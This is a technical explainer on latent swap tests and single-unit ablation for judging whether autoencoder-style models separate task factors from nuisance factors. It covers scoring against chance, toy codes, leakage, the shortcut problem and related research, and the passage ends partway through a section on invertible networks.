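# Latent swap tests and single-unit ablation: what they show about the factors a model has learned

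## Task factors, nuisance factors and the claim that a model has separated them

Latent swap tests and single-unit ablation are experiments on neural networks that turn an input into a list of numbers and then produce an output from them. In both, the experimenter changes some of the numbers and observes the effect on the output. Researchers use the results to argue that a network separates the properties of the input that matter for its task from those that don't. A network that mixes the two can fail on new data. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, give the example of a face recogniser that associates a person's identity with the lighting in the photographs. They expect it to do badly under other lighting.

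### Factors, codes and probes

A *factor of variation* is any property that differs between examples in a dataset. MNIST, for example, is a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Two images of a 7 can differ in many pixels, but a few factors, such as how far the digit leans and how thick the stroke is, account for much of the difference. Some factors are easy to measure. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) defines slant as the angle by which the image must be sheared sideways to set the digit upright, and thickness as twice the average distance from the centre line of the stroke to its edge.

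If the task is to name the digit, then identity is the *task factor*, the one a model must determine to do its task. Slant and thickness are *nuisance factors*, which change the image but not the correct answer. The division depends on the task. For someone trying to identify the writer, slant would matter a good deal and the digit would be a nuisance factor. This is roughly why Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding little. They contrasted this with invariance, where a model loses all sensitivity to a nuisance factor. The two tests are for models that separate factors, since a model that has discarded slant has none to swap.

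An *encoder* is a network that turns an input x into a vector z, called the *code* or latent vector. Each coordinate of the code is a *unit*. A *decoder* is a network that turns a code back into an output. An *autoencoder* is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output resembles the input, typically by reducing the squared difference between them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the code may have only a dozen units, so the encoder cannot copy the image pixel by pixel. The code has to be a more compact description, and factors such as identity and slant are likely candidates for what it contains.

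A plain autoencoder's decoder is trained only on codes that come from real inputs, so a code picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. This weakness matters for both tests. The *variational autoencoder*, from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), partly fixes it. Its encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each unit instead of a single value. During training, the decoder receives the code z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The training objective also penalises the encoder when its distribution over codes strays far from a standard normal one. The decoder is therefore trained on a neighbourhood of codes around each input. An experimenter who needs a single code per input can use the means.

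A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a factor directly from the code. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest kind, which multiplies the units by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and converts the result to one probability per class. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model as it was, which is why they compared probes to thermometers. A probe tests whether information about a factor is present in some part of a model, but finding that information doesn't show that the model learned it. In an untrained MNIST classifier with random weights, probes on the network's layers brought the error in naming digits down from 8% to 2%.

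### The divided code

Early attempts to separate "style" from "content" mostly multiplied two groups of units together, which requires a weight for every three-way combination of units. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, wanted a method that worked in an ordinary autoencoder. They divided the code into two groups of units. The first, here called the *task block*, has to classify the input and also helps to reconstruct it. The second, the *nuisance block*, only helps to reconstruct it. The reasoning is that the label "5" is not enough to redraw a particular 5, so the nuisance block must supply the other details, such as slant and width.

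Their training objective adds up three costs:

reconstruction error + β × classification error + γ × C, where C = ½ Σᵢⱼ cov(yᵢ, zⱼ)²

Here yᵢ is a unit of the task block, zⱼ is a unit of the nuisance block, and cov is their covariance across a batch of examples. The penalty C grows when the two blocks vary together. This discourages the nuisance block from also storing the class, but only partly, because covariance measures only linear dependence.

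For MNIST, the task block had ten units, one per digit, and the nuisance block had two. Holding the digit fixed and moving one nuisance unit through its range produced rows of the same digit in different styles, including different slants. On a set of face photographs, Cheung and colleagues encoded a face, replaced the expression label and kept the nuisance block. The decoded face changed its expression and largely kept its other features. Without the penalty, changing the label had no effect, because expression had spread over the hundreds of nuisance units. They described this as expression "leaking" into the other block, and *leakage* is still a good word for information about one factor in the block meant for another. They judged these results by eye because no standard benchmark for separation existed at the time.

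In 2018, Jaiswal and colleagues replaced the covariance penalty with competition between a predictor and a decoder. The predictor classifies the digit from the task block. The decoder receives the nuisance block intact but sees the task block only through dropout, which sets units to zero at random. If the decoder had clean access to the task block, that block could hold everything and leave the nuisance block empty. Because the decoder cannot rely on the task block, training moves whatever is useful for reconstruction into the nuisance block, while the predictor's loss keeps task-relevant information in the task block. Both blocks could still store the same information, so two more networks learn to predict each block from the other, and the encoder learns to make those predictions inaccurate. The method needs no labels for the nuisance factors.

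They tried it on MNIST digits rotated by one of five angles. A classifier reading the task block recovered the angle 33.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was 40.9% for the same model without the two adversarial networks and 58.6% for the hidden layer of an ordinary digit classifier. A classifier reading the nuisance block got the angle right 77% of the time, so the rotation information had mostly, but not completely, moved there. A year later, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, explicitly limited how much information the task block could carry and how strongly the blocks could depend on each other. This reduced accuracy from the task block to 20.0%, which is chance.

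Recent models still divide the code, although these objectives have fallen out of use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a robot-control system with one encoder for the task and another for the visual surroundings. A training term closely related to the 2014 penalty discourages covariance between their outputs. *SAGE* (2026) splits a code into common and salient parts and uses swaps during training. *SplitJEPA* (2026) learns its two blocks without reconstruction, so there is no image to inspect.

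### Two tests and four claims

A *swap test* decodes one input's task block together with another input's nuisance block. It checks whether the output keeps the first input's task factor (*preservation*) and takes on the second's nuisance factor (*transfer*). *Single-unit ablation* replaces one unit's value with a fixed or uninformative one before decoding, and checks which factors in the output change. In both tests, a *judge* (a separately trained classifier or a person) identifies the factors in the output.

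Latent swap tests and single-unit ablation are both in current use. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) uses swaps of latent units between two images as its visual evidence that factors have been separated. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports an experiment that sets chosen latent units to zero in a model of brain recordings to find out what those units do.

Suppose someone takes a thin upright 3 and a thick slanted 8, swaps their nuisance blocks, and gets a thick slanted 3. It is a persuasive picture. It is also easy to read as proof of four different things at once:

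1. Presence: the factor is in the code, so that someone holding the whole code could work out its value.
2. Confinement: the factor is in one block only. The nuisance block gives away the slant and the task block does not.
3. Decoder use: the decoder takes the factor from that block when it produces the output.
4. Prediction use: the model's own answers to its task depend on the factor.

A well-separated model satisfies the first three claims for both task and nuisance factors. The claim about use in prediction should hold only for task factors, since the model's answers should depend on identity but not on slant. Each of the last three claims implies that the factor is present, at least when the predictor works from the code. Beyond that, no claim on the list guarantees another.

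Models fairly often encode a factor without confining it to one block of the code. *SplitJEPA* compares two methods that share one encoder, so both have the same information available. One method separates that information almost perfectly into two blocks, while the other leaves it mixed. A probe on the whole code would not distinguish the two methods.

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) formally distinguishes confinement, a property of the encoder, from how the decoder uses the blocks. Confinement is called feature disentangling, and it holds when each block encodes its own factor and not the other. Swap tests examine the decoder property, called data disentangling. For example, given the viewpoint block of one car image and the remaining block of another, the decoder should render the second car from the first car's viewpoint.

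In their 2018 work on rotated digits, Jaiswal and colleagues decoded each block separately and reported that images from the task block showed the digit and nothing about its rotation. But they made these images with new decoders, trained afterwards on the frozen encoder. The images are therefore evidence of what a new decoder can recover from each block, not direct evidence of how the model's original decoder combined them. A classifier could also still predict the angle from the task block at well above chance, so the images did not show all the information in that block.

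A decoded image gives the least direct evidence for the claim that a model uses a factor in prediction, because in these models the predictor and the decoder are separate networks and the image has passed only through the decoder. Researchers who probe language models have found a similar gap between the information a representation contains and the information a model uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested experimentally whether the two are the same, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found that people had interpreted good probe results in several ways, some better justified than others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probes measure availability and not causal use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still warn readers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

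In the best version of the 2019 model trained on rotated digits, the task block held no readable trace of the angle across the five training angles, and accuracy on those angles was 98.1%. Accuracy fell to 87.3% at ±55 degrees and 73.2% at ±65 degrees, which the model had never seen. These results were better than the 2018 model's, so the cleaner block probably helped, but the predictions still depended on rotation outside the training range. The finding that the task block excluded rotation therefore applies only to the training angles, where it was checked.

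*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) describes an ablation that removes part of a network's response and measures the damage to a fixed readout. The damage shows how heavily that readout depended on the missing part, but not whether a newly fitted readout could have recovered the quantity from what was left. Ablation by itself therefore tests whether information is used, and showing whether it is present takes further argument.

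### A toy world

With real images it is often hard to tell which of the four claims has failed, because nobody knows exactly what the code contains. A toy example avoids this problem. It has one task factor t and one nuisance factor n, each either +1 or −1. For instance, t could be "3 or 8" and n could be "upright or slanted". The factors are balanced and independent, so all four combinations are equally likely. The input is just the pair (t, n), with no noise. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses a similar balanced design, with shape and colour as the two factors, but adds noise.

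The model has an encoder, a code with a task block and a nuisance block, a decoder, and a predictor. The decoder outputs a pair of values, and the predictor estimates t from the task block. In the ideal case, each block is a single unit, with the task block equal to t and the nuisance block equal to n. The decoder then copies both blocks, and the predictor copies the task block.

All four claims are then easy to check. Both factors can be read from the code, so presence holds. The task block alone predicts n no better than chance, and the same is true of the nuisance block and t, so each factor is confined to its own block. When the task block of the input (+1, +1) is combined with the nuisance block of (−1, −1), the decoder outputs (+1, −1), taking t from the first input and n from the second. Setting the nuisance unit to +1 for every input makes n +1 in every output and leaves t unchanged.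 The prediction depends only on t.

Because only four inputs exist, we can write out a code for this world in full and see exactly where each factor lies. If a test leads to a wrong conclusion about such a code, sampling error and incomplete training can't be the cause, so the fault is in the reasoning from the test to the claim.

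## How a swap test is run and scored

A swap test needs a model with a divided code and two inputs, A and B. It has four steps:

1. Choose A and B, and record the task factor and nuisance factor of each.
2. Encode both inputs, which gives task(A), nuisance(A), task(B) and nuisance(B).
3. Join task(A) to nuisance(B) and decode the result.
4. Identify the factors in the output. Compare its task factor with A's and its nuisance factor with B's.

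Most experimenters also decode task(B) with nuisance(A), which gives a second trial from the same pair.

Let f be the process that turns a task factor t and a nuisance factor n into an input, so that A = f(t_A, n_A) and B = f(t_B, n_B). A perfect swap satisfies

Dec(task(A), nuisance(B)) = f(t_A, n_B)

where Dec is the decoder. This is the data disentangling property of Szabó and colleagues, who require it for every possible A and B. When A and B are the same input, the equation just says that the model reconstructs it. Reconstruction is therefore the easiest case, and it makes sense to check it first. If the decoder can't reproduce A from A's own code, a failed swap is weak evidence about separation.

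### Preservation, transfer and chance

The preservation and transfer scores are the shares of swaps that pass each check. Each score needs its own chance level, as the toy world shows. Suppose the encoder writes both factors into the task block and the decoder ignores the nuisance block. Every swap then returns A unchanged. Preservation is 100%, but transfer is 50%, because two random inputs have the same n half the time. The average of 75% looks fairly good even though the model has not separated the factors.

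With k equally common values, the chance level is 1/k, or 10% for ten digits and 50% for a two-way slant. It is higher when some values are more common than others. If 90% of the digits are upright, a decoder that always keeps A's slant will match B's slant 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and one that draws everything upright will match it 90% of the time. It is safer to compare the score with the higher figure. Rescaling the score as (score − chance) / (1 − chance) sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1, which makes factors with different numbers of values easier to compare.

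The choice of pairs matters just as much. The table gives the scores of two useless decoders in the toy world, one that always returns A and one that always returns B.

| Pairs | Always returns A | Always returns B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | preservation 100%, transfer 50% | preservation 50%, transfer 100% |
| Same t, different n | preservation 100%, transfer 0% | preservation 100%, transfer 100% |
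| Different t, same n | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | preservation 0%, transfer 100% |
| Both different | preservation 100%, transfer 0% | preservation 0%, transfer 100% |

If A and B are both 7s, the correct output is a 7 with B's slant. B already matches this, so a decoder that copies B gets a perfect score. Pairs that differ in both digit and slant are the best default, because a decoder that copies either A or B fails on them.

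Real inputs have more than two factors, so it helps to match A and B on the factors not being studied. In *Dual Swap Disentangling*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2018) swapped the identity blocks of MNIST digits and found that the swap usually carried over some stroke thickness too. They attributed this to the data, which contain more thin 1s than thin 8s. The identity block might store the thickness of the digit it came from, or the decoder might draw 8s thicker than 1s. Pairs matched on thickness can separate these explanations, because swapping their identity blocks would change the thickness only if the decoder draws some digits thicker than others.

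### Reading the output

The most common presentation is a grid of images. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) places test digits along the top and down the left side. Each cell combines the task block of the digit at the top of its column with the nuisance block of the digit at the left of its row. In a good grid, every column shows one digit and every row shows one handwriting style, so anyone can spot a failure by eye without labeling the images.

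A grid doesn't give a success rate. Szabó and colleagues outlined the wrong viewpoints in red in a grid of cars on photographic backgrounds, and reported that the viewpoint transferred correctly more often than not, but they gave no count. Small grids can also be erratic. Feng and colleagues trained their model with different proportions of labelled pairs and showed digit swaps for each. The digits kept their angle at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70 percent, but not at the other settings. A handful of images is probably too small a sample, since the model is unlikely to have got worse at 60 percent and recovered at 70. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, recommend grids only as a supplement to numerical scores, partly because flattering examples are so easy to pick.

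When f is known, the experimenter can render the correct answer and measure the distance to it. Ge, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose in *Zero-Shot Synthesis with Group-Supervised Learning* (2020). It has 1.56 million images of letters, covering every combination of 52 letters, 3 sizes, 10 letter colours, 10 background colours and 100 fonts. They assembled new images from blocks of different inputs and compared them with the true ones. The mean squared error was 0.0014 for their model and 0.0254 for an autoencoder whose blocks they trained directly on the labels. A plain autoencoder, with units assigned to factors after training, scored 0.1877.

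This is the closest a test can get to the equation above, but it is rarely possible outside synthetic data. The distance also combines all the factors into one number and weights them unequally. A wrong background colour alters most of the pixels, while a wrong font may alter only a few along the edge of the letter. A low error is good evidence of a correct swap, but we can't tell from a moderate error which factor went wrong.

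Preservation and transfer require a separate answer for each factor, which a judge can give if it is asked about the factors themselves. *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020) describes a model that exchanges texture and structure between photographs. Human raters took its hybrids for real photographs 31.0% of the time, compared with 24.4% for StyleGAN2, a well-known image generator. This test measures realism, so a decoder that always returned a sharp copy of A would do very well on it and transfer nothing. Even a judge that names factors can misread blurred outputs, so its accuracy on real images may not hold for the decoder's outputs.

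The last method is to encode the output again and compare its blocks with task(A) and nuisance(B). It needs neither labels nor a judge, but the score depends on the same encoder that is being tested. Suppose the toy model has both factors in the task block and a nuisance block that is 0 for every input. The swap returns A, and re-encoding it gives A's task block and a nuisance block of 0, which equals nuisance(B). The model therefore gets a perfect score even though the swap transferred nothing from B.

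A version of the test that seems stricter swaps the blocks, decodes, re-encodes, swaps the blocks back, decodes again, and checks whether the results match the original inputs. The same toy model also passes this version, because both swaps return A and B unchanged. Re-encoding can reveal that a model's encoder and decoder are inconsistent, but it can't replace an independent measurement of the factors.

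### Moving one unit at a time

Swapping a whole block doesn't show how the factors are arranged inside it. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* swaps units one at a time. Each unit in its model is a vector from a learned list, so an experimenter can't vary it smoothly the way Cheung and colleagues varied their nuisance units, and a swap is the natural alternative. The procedure replaces A's first unit with B's, decodes the result, restores the original unit and moves on to the second. The model has one and a half times as many units as the data have factors, so each swap should change one factor or none.

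According to the paper, the model's swaps consistently changed a single factor. Swaps in QLAE, a rival model that also picks its values from a learned list, sometimes turned the object or left artefacts elsewhere in the scene.

If a swap changes nothing, the model may not use that unit, or A and B may share the value it holds. Distinguishing these cases requires swapping the unit across a range of pairs.

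The same paper also makes the swaps cumulative, replacing the first unit, then the first two, and so on until A's code has become B's. Every intermediate image should contain only factor values found in A or B, which a viewer can check without knowing which unit holds which factor. QLAE and the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier penalty on its code, both produced a light blue wall that was in neither original, but the new model didn't.

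This evidence is suggestive but thin. It consists of a few images that readers must judge by eye, taken from the best-scoring training run of each model. The paper also reports numerical separation scores, but those measure the code, not the swapped images.

### Finding the units and scoring many factors

Models trained without labels have no blocks assigned in advance, so the tester must first find which units carry which factor, and swaps can also be used for this. Barami and colleagues describe a search that exchanges a candidate group of units between two inputs, decodes the result and asks a judge which factor changed. If the same factor changes consistently, the search assigns the group to that factor. It penalises large groups because exchanging the entire code would change every factor.

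The search is slow because every candidate needs decoding and judging. For their published results, Barami and colleagues used a quicker method, training a classifier to predict each factor from the code and choosing the units it relied on most. On one existing model, replacing the earlier manual assignment of units with this method raised the swap score from 0.69 to 0.70. A related score, which uses randomly sampled values instead of values from a second input, rose from 0.67 to 0.71. A poor swap score can therefore be partly due to a poor choice of units.

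The benchmark covers six datasets of video, audio and time series, with swap tests run on the video and audio. For M-Swap, the main swap score, the experimenter freezes the units for one factor, such as hair colour, and changes the units for all the others. A judge then reads every factor from the output. The judge should identify the frozen factor correctly every time, and its accuracy on the original values of the other factors should fall to chance. The experimenter repeats this for each factor, then averages the results for the frozen and changed factors into one score.

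The first half tests preservation. The second half is weaker than a test of transfer. It checks only that the other factors have changed, not that they have the intended new values, so a decoder that scrambled them would pass.

M-Swap also has a high baseline. A decoder whose output has nothing to do with the code would still score 0.60 on the benchmark's dSprites-Static videos, which show moving shapes and have six factors with 9, 3, 8, 8, 6 and 3 possible values. The judge would identify the frozen factor's value only by chance, about 20% of the time on average. The other factors would also be at chance, which counts as perfect, so the score is the mean of 0.20 and 1.

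A plain variational autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder both scored 0.60 on this dataset, so they had probably separated nothing. The benchmark's second measure, which unlike the first checks whether a factor reached its new value, supports this. For both models, the factors that had moved matched their source in 17% of frames, about what guessing would give. Barami and colleagues' own model, SSM-SKD, scored highest, at 0.78. If the scale is adjusted so that 0.60 counts as 0 and 1 stays at 1, its score becomes 0.45, so it had real control over the factors but was less than halfway from chance to perfect. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that the score is biased upwards and suggest combining its two halves with a geometric mean, which would lower a model's score more for failing one of them.

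Some other results are much better. SSM-SKD scored 0.94 on animated game characters and 0.93 on videos of simple 3D scenes, but only 0.65 on synthesised music.

Barami and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, as a replacement for judges trained on each dataset. On 100 samples from real videos of people talking, its labels matched human ones every time for sex, 92% of the time for background colour and 63% of the time for shirt colour. The samples were real frames, not swapped outputs, so the figures don't measure how well GPT-4o labels images that contain a decoder's mistakes.

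When GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the judgements, SSM-SKD's score on the game characters fell from 0.94 to 0.76. The judge can't explain the whole drop, because scores that use no decoded images fell too. The ranking of models hardly changed when Barami and colleagues averaged four measures, but it was less stable on the swap score alone, where the β-VAE went from last of six to third on the 3D scenes. A general-purpose judge seems good enough for rough comparisons between models, but scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

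### Training on swaps and then testing on them

Many of the models that do well on swap tests learned by swapping. The basic training loss uses the pairs that make the weakest tests, those with the same task factor. If A and B are both 7s, exchanging their task blocks should make no difference, so the correct outputs are A and B themselves:

loss = ‖A − Dec(task(B), nuisance(A))‖² + ‖B − Dec(task(A), nuisance(B))‖²

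Szabó and colleagues trained on this loss in 2017. The only label it requires is that the two inputs share a factor. It is not sufficient by itself, because a decoder that ignores the task block can satisfy it.

Mathieu and colleagues had already faced this problem in 2016. For two inputs from different classes, they had no true image of the hybrid to compare with the output. They therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real images of a class from decoded hybrids. They also trained the model to produce hybrids that the discriminator would classify as real, so the decoder had to draw the right class. They found that the model did not separate the factors without this adversarial training.

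They also used probes to test whether each block encoded identity. On the game characters, a probe on the nuisance block misclassified identity 59.8% of the time, compared with 60.7% for random guessing and 5.2% for a probe on the task block. On faces, the nuisance block gave an error of 96.4%, exactly the chance level. These results are stronger evidence of confinement than the grids are, but only for identity, because the task block was never probed for pose or lighting.

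Feng and colleagues also wanted to use unlabelled pairs. They applied the basic loss where they knew which factor a pair shared. For other pairs, they swapped a random part of the code, decoded, re-encoded and swapped back, and trained the model to recover the originals. Exchanging the digit identity tended to change the angle when the model was trained without this double swap, but most outputs kept their angle when the double swap was included. The double swap has the loophole described above, but the labelled pairs help to close it.

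Ge and colleagues combined the same two ideas in 2020 and extended them to several factors. They chose pairs that shared exactly one factor, so swapping that factor's block between the two should change nothing. If the block also held a second factor, on which the pair differed, the swap could change the output and raise the loss.

It is circular to train a model to produce good swaps and then offer good swaps as proof of separation. Mathieu and colleagues said their test was "analogous to the sampling technique employed during training". Passing on new images is still worth something, just as test accuracy is for a classifier. But it mostly confirms that the training worked, and training can work without confining each factor to its own block. In Ge and colleagues' letter model, whose outputs closely matched the true images, a probe could still identify the size from the letter-identity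 block 92% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

One remedy is to hold out combinations of factors. In the toy world, this means training the model on three of the four inputs, leaving out (−1, −1), and then joining the task block of (−1, +1) to the nuisance block of (+1, −1). The correct output is the missing input. A decoder that handles t and n separately will produce it, but one that has memorised three answers would do so only by chance.

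Mathieu and colleagues came close to this with faces. Their model transferred head positions to people who didn't appear in those positions in the training data. They also tested entirely new identities, which worked well for the game characters but less well for photographs of toys, where the training set had only 25 objects. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* avoids the circularity because it doesn't train on swaps, but it trains on the whole dataset and leaves unseen combinations to future work.

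The other remedy is to use a judge that had no part in the training. This rules out the model's own encoder and also the discriminator, because the model has learned to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Likewise, if a search that finds units by swapping uses the same judge and the same pairs to choose units and to score them, it will favour units that happen to score well with that judge.

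Ge and colleagues ran an experiment that used both remedies. They removed many of the poses for half of the classes in a set of toy vehicle photographs. Their model filled the gaps with images made by recombining blocks. They trained a separate classifier on the completed set and tested it on 37,469 images. It was about 7 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained without the new images, and roughly as accurate as one trained on all the real poses. Enlarging the training set to the same size by cropping, flipping and resizing the existing photographs helped less. The classifier was not trained with the swap loss, so the recombined images must have carried usable information about the vehicles in the missing poses.

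## When information sits in the wrong part of the code

In the toy world, we can deliberately put a factor in the wrong block and see which tests detect it. All three codes below reconstruct every input perfectly. In each swap, the first input supplies the task block and the second supplies the nuisance block.

In toy code A, the task block holds t, and the nuisance block has two units, one for t and one for n. The decoder reads only the nuisance block, so every swap returns the second input. Pairs with the same t therefore pass, and random pairs preserve t half the time.

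In toy code B, as in the earlier example, the decoder ignores the nuisance block and takes both factors from the task block. The only change is that the nuisance block now holds n.

Toy code C has the same encoder as code A, with t in both blocks. Its decoder takes t from the task block and n from the nuisance block and doesn't use the second copy of t, so every swap passes.

| Code | Random pairs | Same t, different n | Probe for t on the nuisance block | Probe for n on the task block |
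|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | 50% (chance) | 50% (chance) |
| A | preservation 50%, transfer 100% | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) |
| B | preservation 100%, transfer 50% | preservation 100%, transfer 0% | 50% (chance) | 100% |
| C | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) |

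Codes A and C share an encoder, so no probe can tell them apart, but a swap test on random pairs can. Code C and the ideal code produce identical swaps, and only a probe on the nuisance block reveals the difference between them. A swap test therefore shows which block the decoder takes a factor from, but not what a block contains.

Good reconstruction doesn't distinguish these codes. When the decoder reconstructs an input, both copies of t come from that input and match, so it makes no difference which one the decoder uses. The copies can differ only in a swap. A network trained only to reconstruct could learn code A, code C, or a decoder that blends the two copies.

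Someone who only wants to edit images can tolerate the leak in code C. But if a hospital shared the nuisance blocks of its patients' photographs as anonymous data because the swaps were good, it would be revealing the patients' identities.

### The shortcut problem

In code A, the encoder puts a complete description of the input into one block and the decoder ignores the other. Szabó and colleagues call this failure the *shortcut problem*, and because of it the basic swap loss is not enough by itself.

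They demonstrated it with rendered cars, with about 3,000 car types for training and 24 viewpoints. The car type was the task factor, and the viewpoint was the nuisance factor. They kept the task block at 1,024 units and set the nuisance block to 2, 16 or 128. With the basic loss alone, the swapped images got worse as the nuisance block grew, because a larger block has room for information about the car as well as the viewpoint.

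One remedy is therefore to make the nuisance block narrow, but nobody knows the right width in advance. Szabó and colleagues describe finding it as time-consuming trial and error. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018) found that this approach was extremely sensitive to the width on MNIST, and that generating even slightly plausible digits required choosing it carefully.

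Szabó and colleagues prefer to fix this with adversarial training. They train a discriminator to distinguish real pairs of images from fake ones. A real pair shows one car from two viewpoints. A fake pair contains a real image of a car and a hybrid, which the decoder makes from that car's task block and the nuisance block of an unrelated image. The hybrid can fool the discriminator only if it shows the same car as the real image. The unrelated image contains no information about that car, so the decoder must get it from the task block. With this loss, the swaps worked equally well at all three widths, but the loss does not guarantee that the encoder represents a viewpoint the same way for every car (the "reference ambiguity").

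The shortcut is harder to prevent without labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them*, Hu, Szabó and colleagues (2017) divided the code into eight parts and trained on random mixtures of two images' parts. They used a double swap much like the one Feng and colleagues used a year later, and trained a discriminator to make the mixtures realistic. An encoder can satisfy both losses perfectly by putting everything in one part and keeping the other seven constant. Each mixture is then a copy of one of the two images, so it looks real and passes the double swap.

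Hu and colleagues therefore added a classifier that is given both images and the mixture and must predict which image each part of the code came from. It cannot do this for a part that has no visible effect. They tested the combination on animated game characters by checking whether the images with the most similar codes shared an attribute such as hair colour. The average precision was 0.62 with the double swap alone, 0.56 with the classifier added, 0.51 with the discriminator added, and 0.70 with both.

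The drop with the classifier alone occurred even though the parts had started to affect the image. They did so through artefacts that let the classifier identify where each part came from, while the meaningful attributes were no better separated. The discriminator removed the artefacts. Even the full model kept some attributes together, such as skin colour and hairstyle, so forcing the decoder to use every part does not ensure that each part holds one factor.

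### Emptying the nuisance block

An adversarial loss on decoded images trains the decoder as well as the encoder. Jha and colleagues noticed the risk that it could train the decoder to ignore leaked information instead of training the encoder to remove it. In the toy world, that would turn code A into code C.

Their alternative works on the encoder. It draws a nuisance block at random, decodes it once with each of the task blocks from two different inputs, encodes the two resulting images, and penalises the encoder if their nuisance blocks differ. Code C fails this check because the two images have different values of t, and the encoder copies t into the nuisance block. But code A passes because its decoder ignores the task block and produces the same image twice. The method must therefore rely on another part of the training objective to rule out code A. It uses a variational autoencoder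 for the nuisance block, and the usual penalty discourages storing t there a second time.

A narrow block can also hold a lot of information. *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) points out that a single continuous number can in principle store an unlimited amount. Noise limits this amount. Suppose a unit stores a × t, with a > 0, and the model adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible probe then recovers t with probability Φ(a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 84% if a equals σ and 60% if a is a quarter of σ. Without noise, the probe is always right, however small a is.

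A variational autoencoder adds noise to its code, but its encoder sets the amount for each unit. Gabbay and Hoshen found that most units in the nuisance block became pure noise, while a few had large means and very small spreads. Those few units behaved like a narrow block with almost no noise. Their method, LORD, fixes the amount of noise and penalises large values, so the encoder can neither reduce the noise nor outweigh it with large values.

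LORD also deals with the leak in code B, where the task block holds the nuisance factor. During training it learns one vector per class and uses it for every image in that class, so the vector cannot encode anything that varies between those images. New images need an encoder, which Gabbay and Hoshen train afterwards to reproduce the learned vectors. The guarantee does not cover this encoder, because it takes individual images as input and could include their nuisance factors in its output.

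Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination Via Leakage Filtering*, argue instead that a model can recombine factors without clearing either block of information that belongs in the other. They penalise leakage only when it shows in the decoded images. If two images share a class, the condition is the same as in the basic swap loss. If their classes differ, a separate embedding that compares classes should place the hybrid close to the image that supplied its task block. Code C satisfies both conditions, so this objective is sensible for recombination but not for confinement.

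Many researchers who do want to remove an unwanted factor from a block train an adversary to read that factor from it, and train the encoder to make the adversary fail. The adversary's failure is weak evidence that the information has gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), an adversary's accuracy at recovering a protected attribute fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0% on the finished encoder. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a simple logistic regression also recovered a considerable amount of the unwanted information after adversarial training, and attributes this to adversaries with too little capacity and to attributes that correlate with the prediction target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal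 and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the adversarial objective can even favour an undesired encoder over the one that removes the feature.

The same gap appears in *concept bottleneck models*, which assign a unit to each human-readable concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and predict the answer from those units. Training requires each unit to predict its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that this requirement doesn't stop the unit from also encoding other information, in the worst case the whole input.

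One experiment measured this on images of simple 3D scenes, where the task was to name an object's shape and its orientation was irrelevant. Beyond what the concepts already explained, the units of a concept bottleneck model removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network's code. Adding a penalty on everything in a unit except its concept reduced the bottleneck model's figure to 0.0%.

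Removing the extra information can reduce accuracy. At the strictest setting, accuracy at naming the shape fell from 100% to 30.1%, because the concepts alone did not determine the answer and the original model had been relying on the leaked information. On some datasets, attempts to correct the model by replacing many units with the true concept values increased the error, probably because the replacement also erased the leaked information.

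### Images that follow the nuisance variables

When a swap fails in an ordinary autoencoder, the cause may be a poor decoder. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided this problem with an invertible classifier. Their network F turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image, and every step is exactly invertible. The decoder is the inverse of F, so it needs no training and loses no information.

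The first numbers in the code are the *logits*, one score per class, from which the network computes its class probabilities. The remaining numbers, the nuisance variables, play no part in classification. Jacobsen and colleagues joined the logits of one image to the nuisance variables of another and inverted the network:

x* = F⁻¹(logits of the first image, nuisance variables of the second)

They call this *metameric sampling*, after metamers, stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer. Here the observer is the classifier, which recovers from x* exactly the logits used to construct it.

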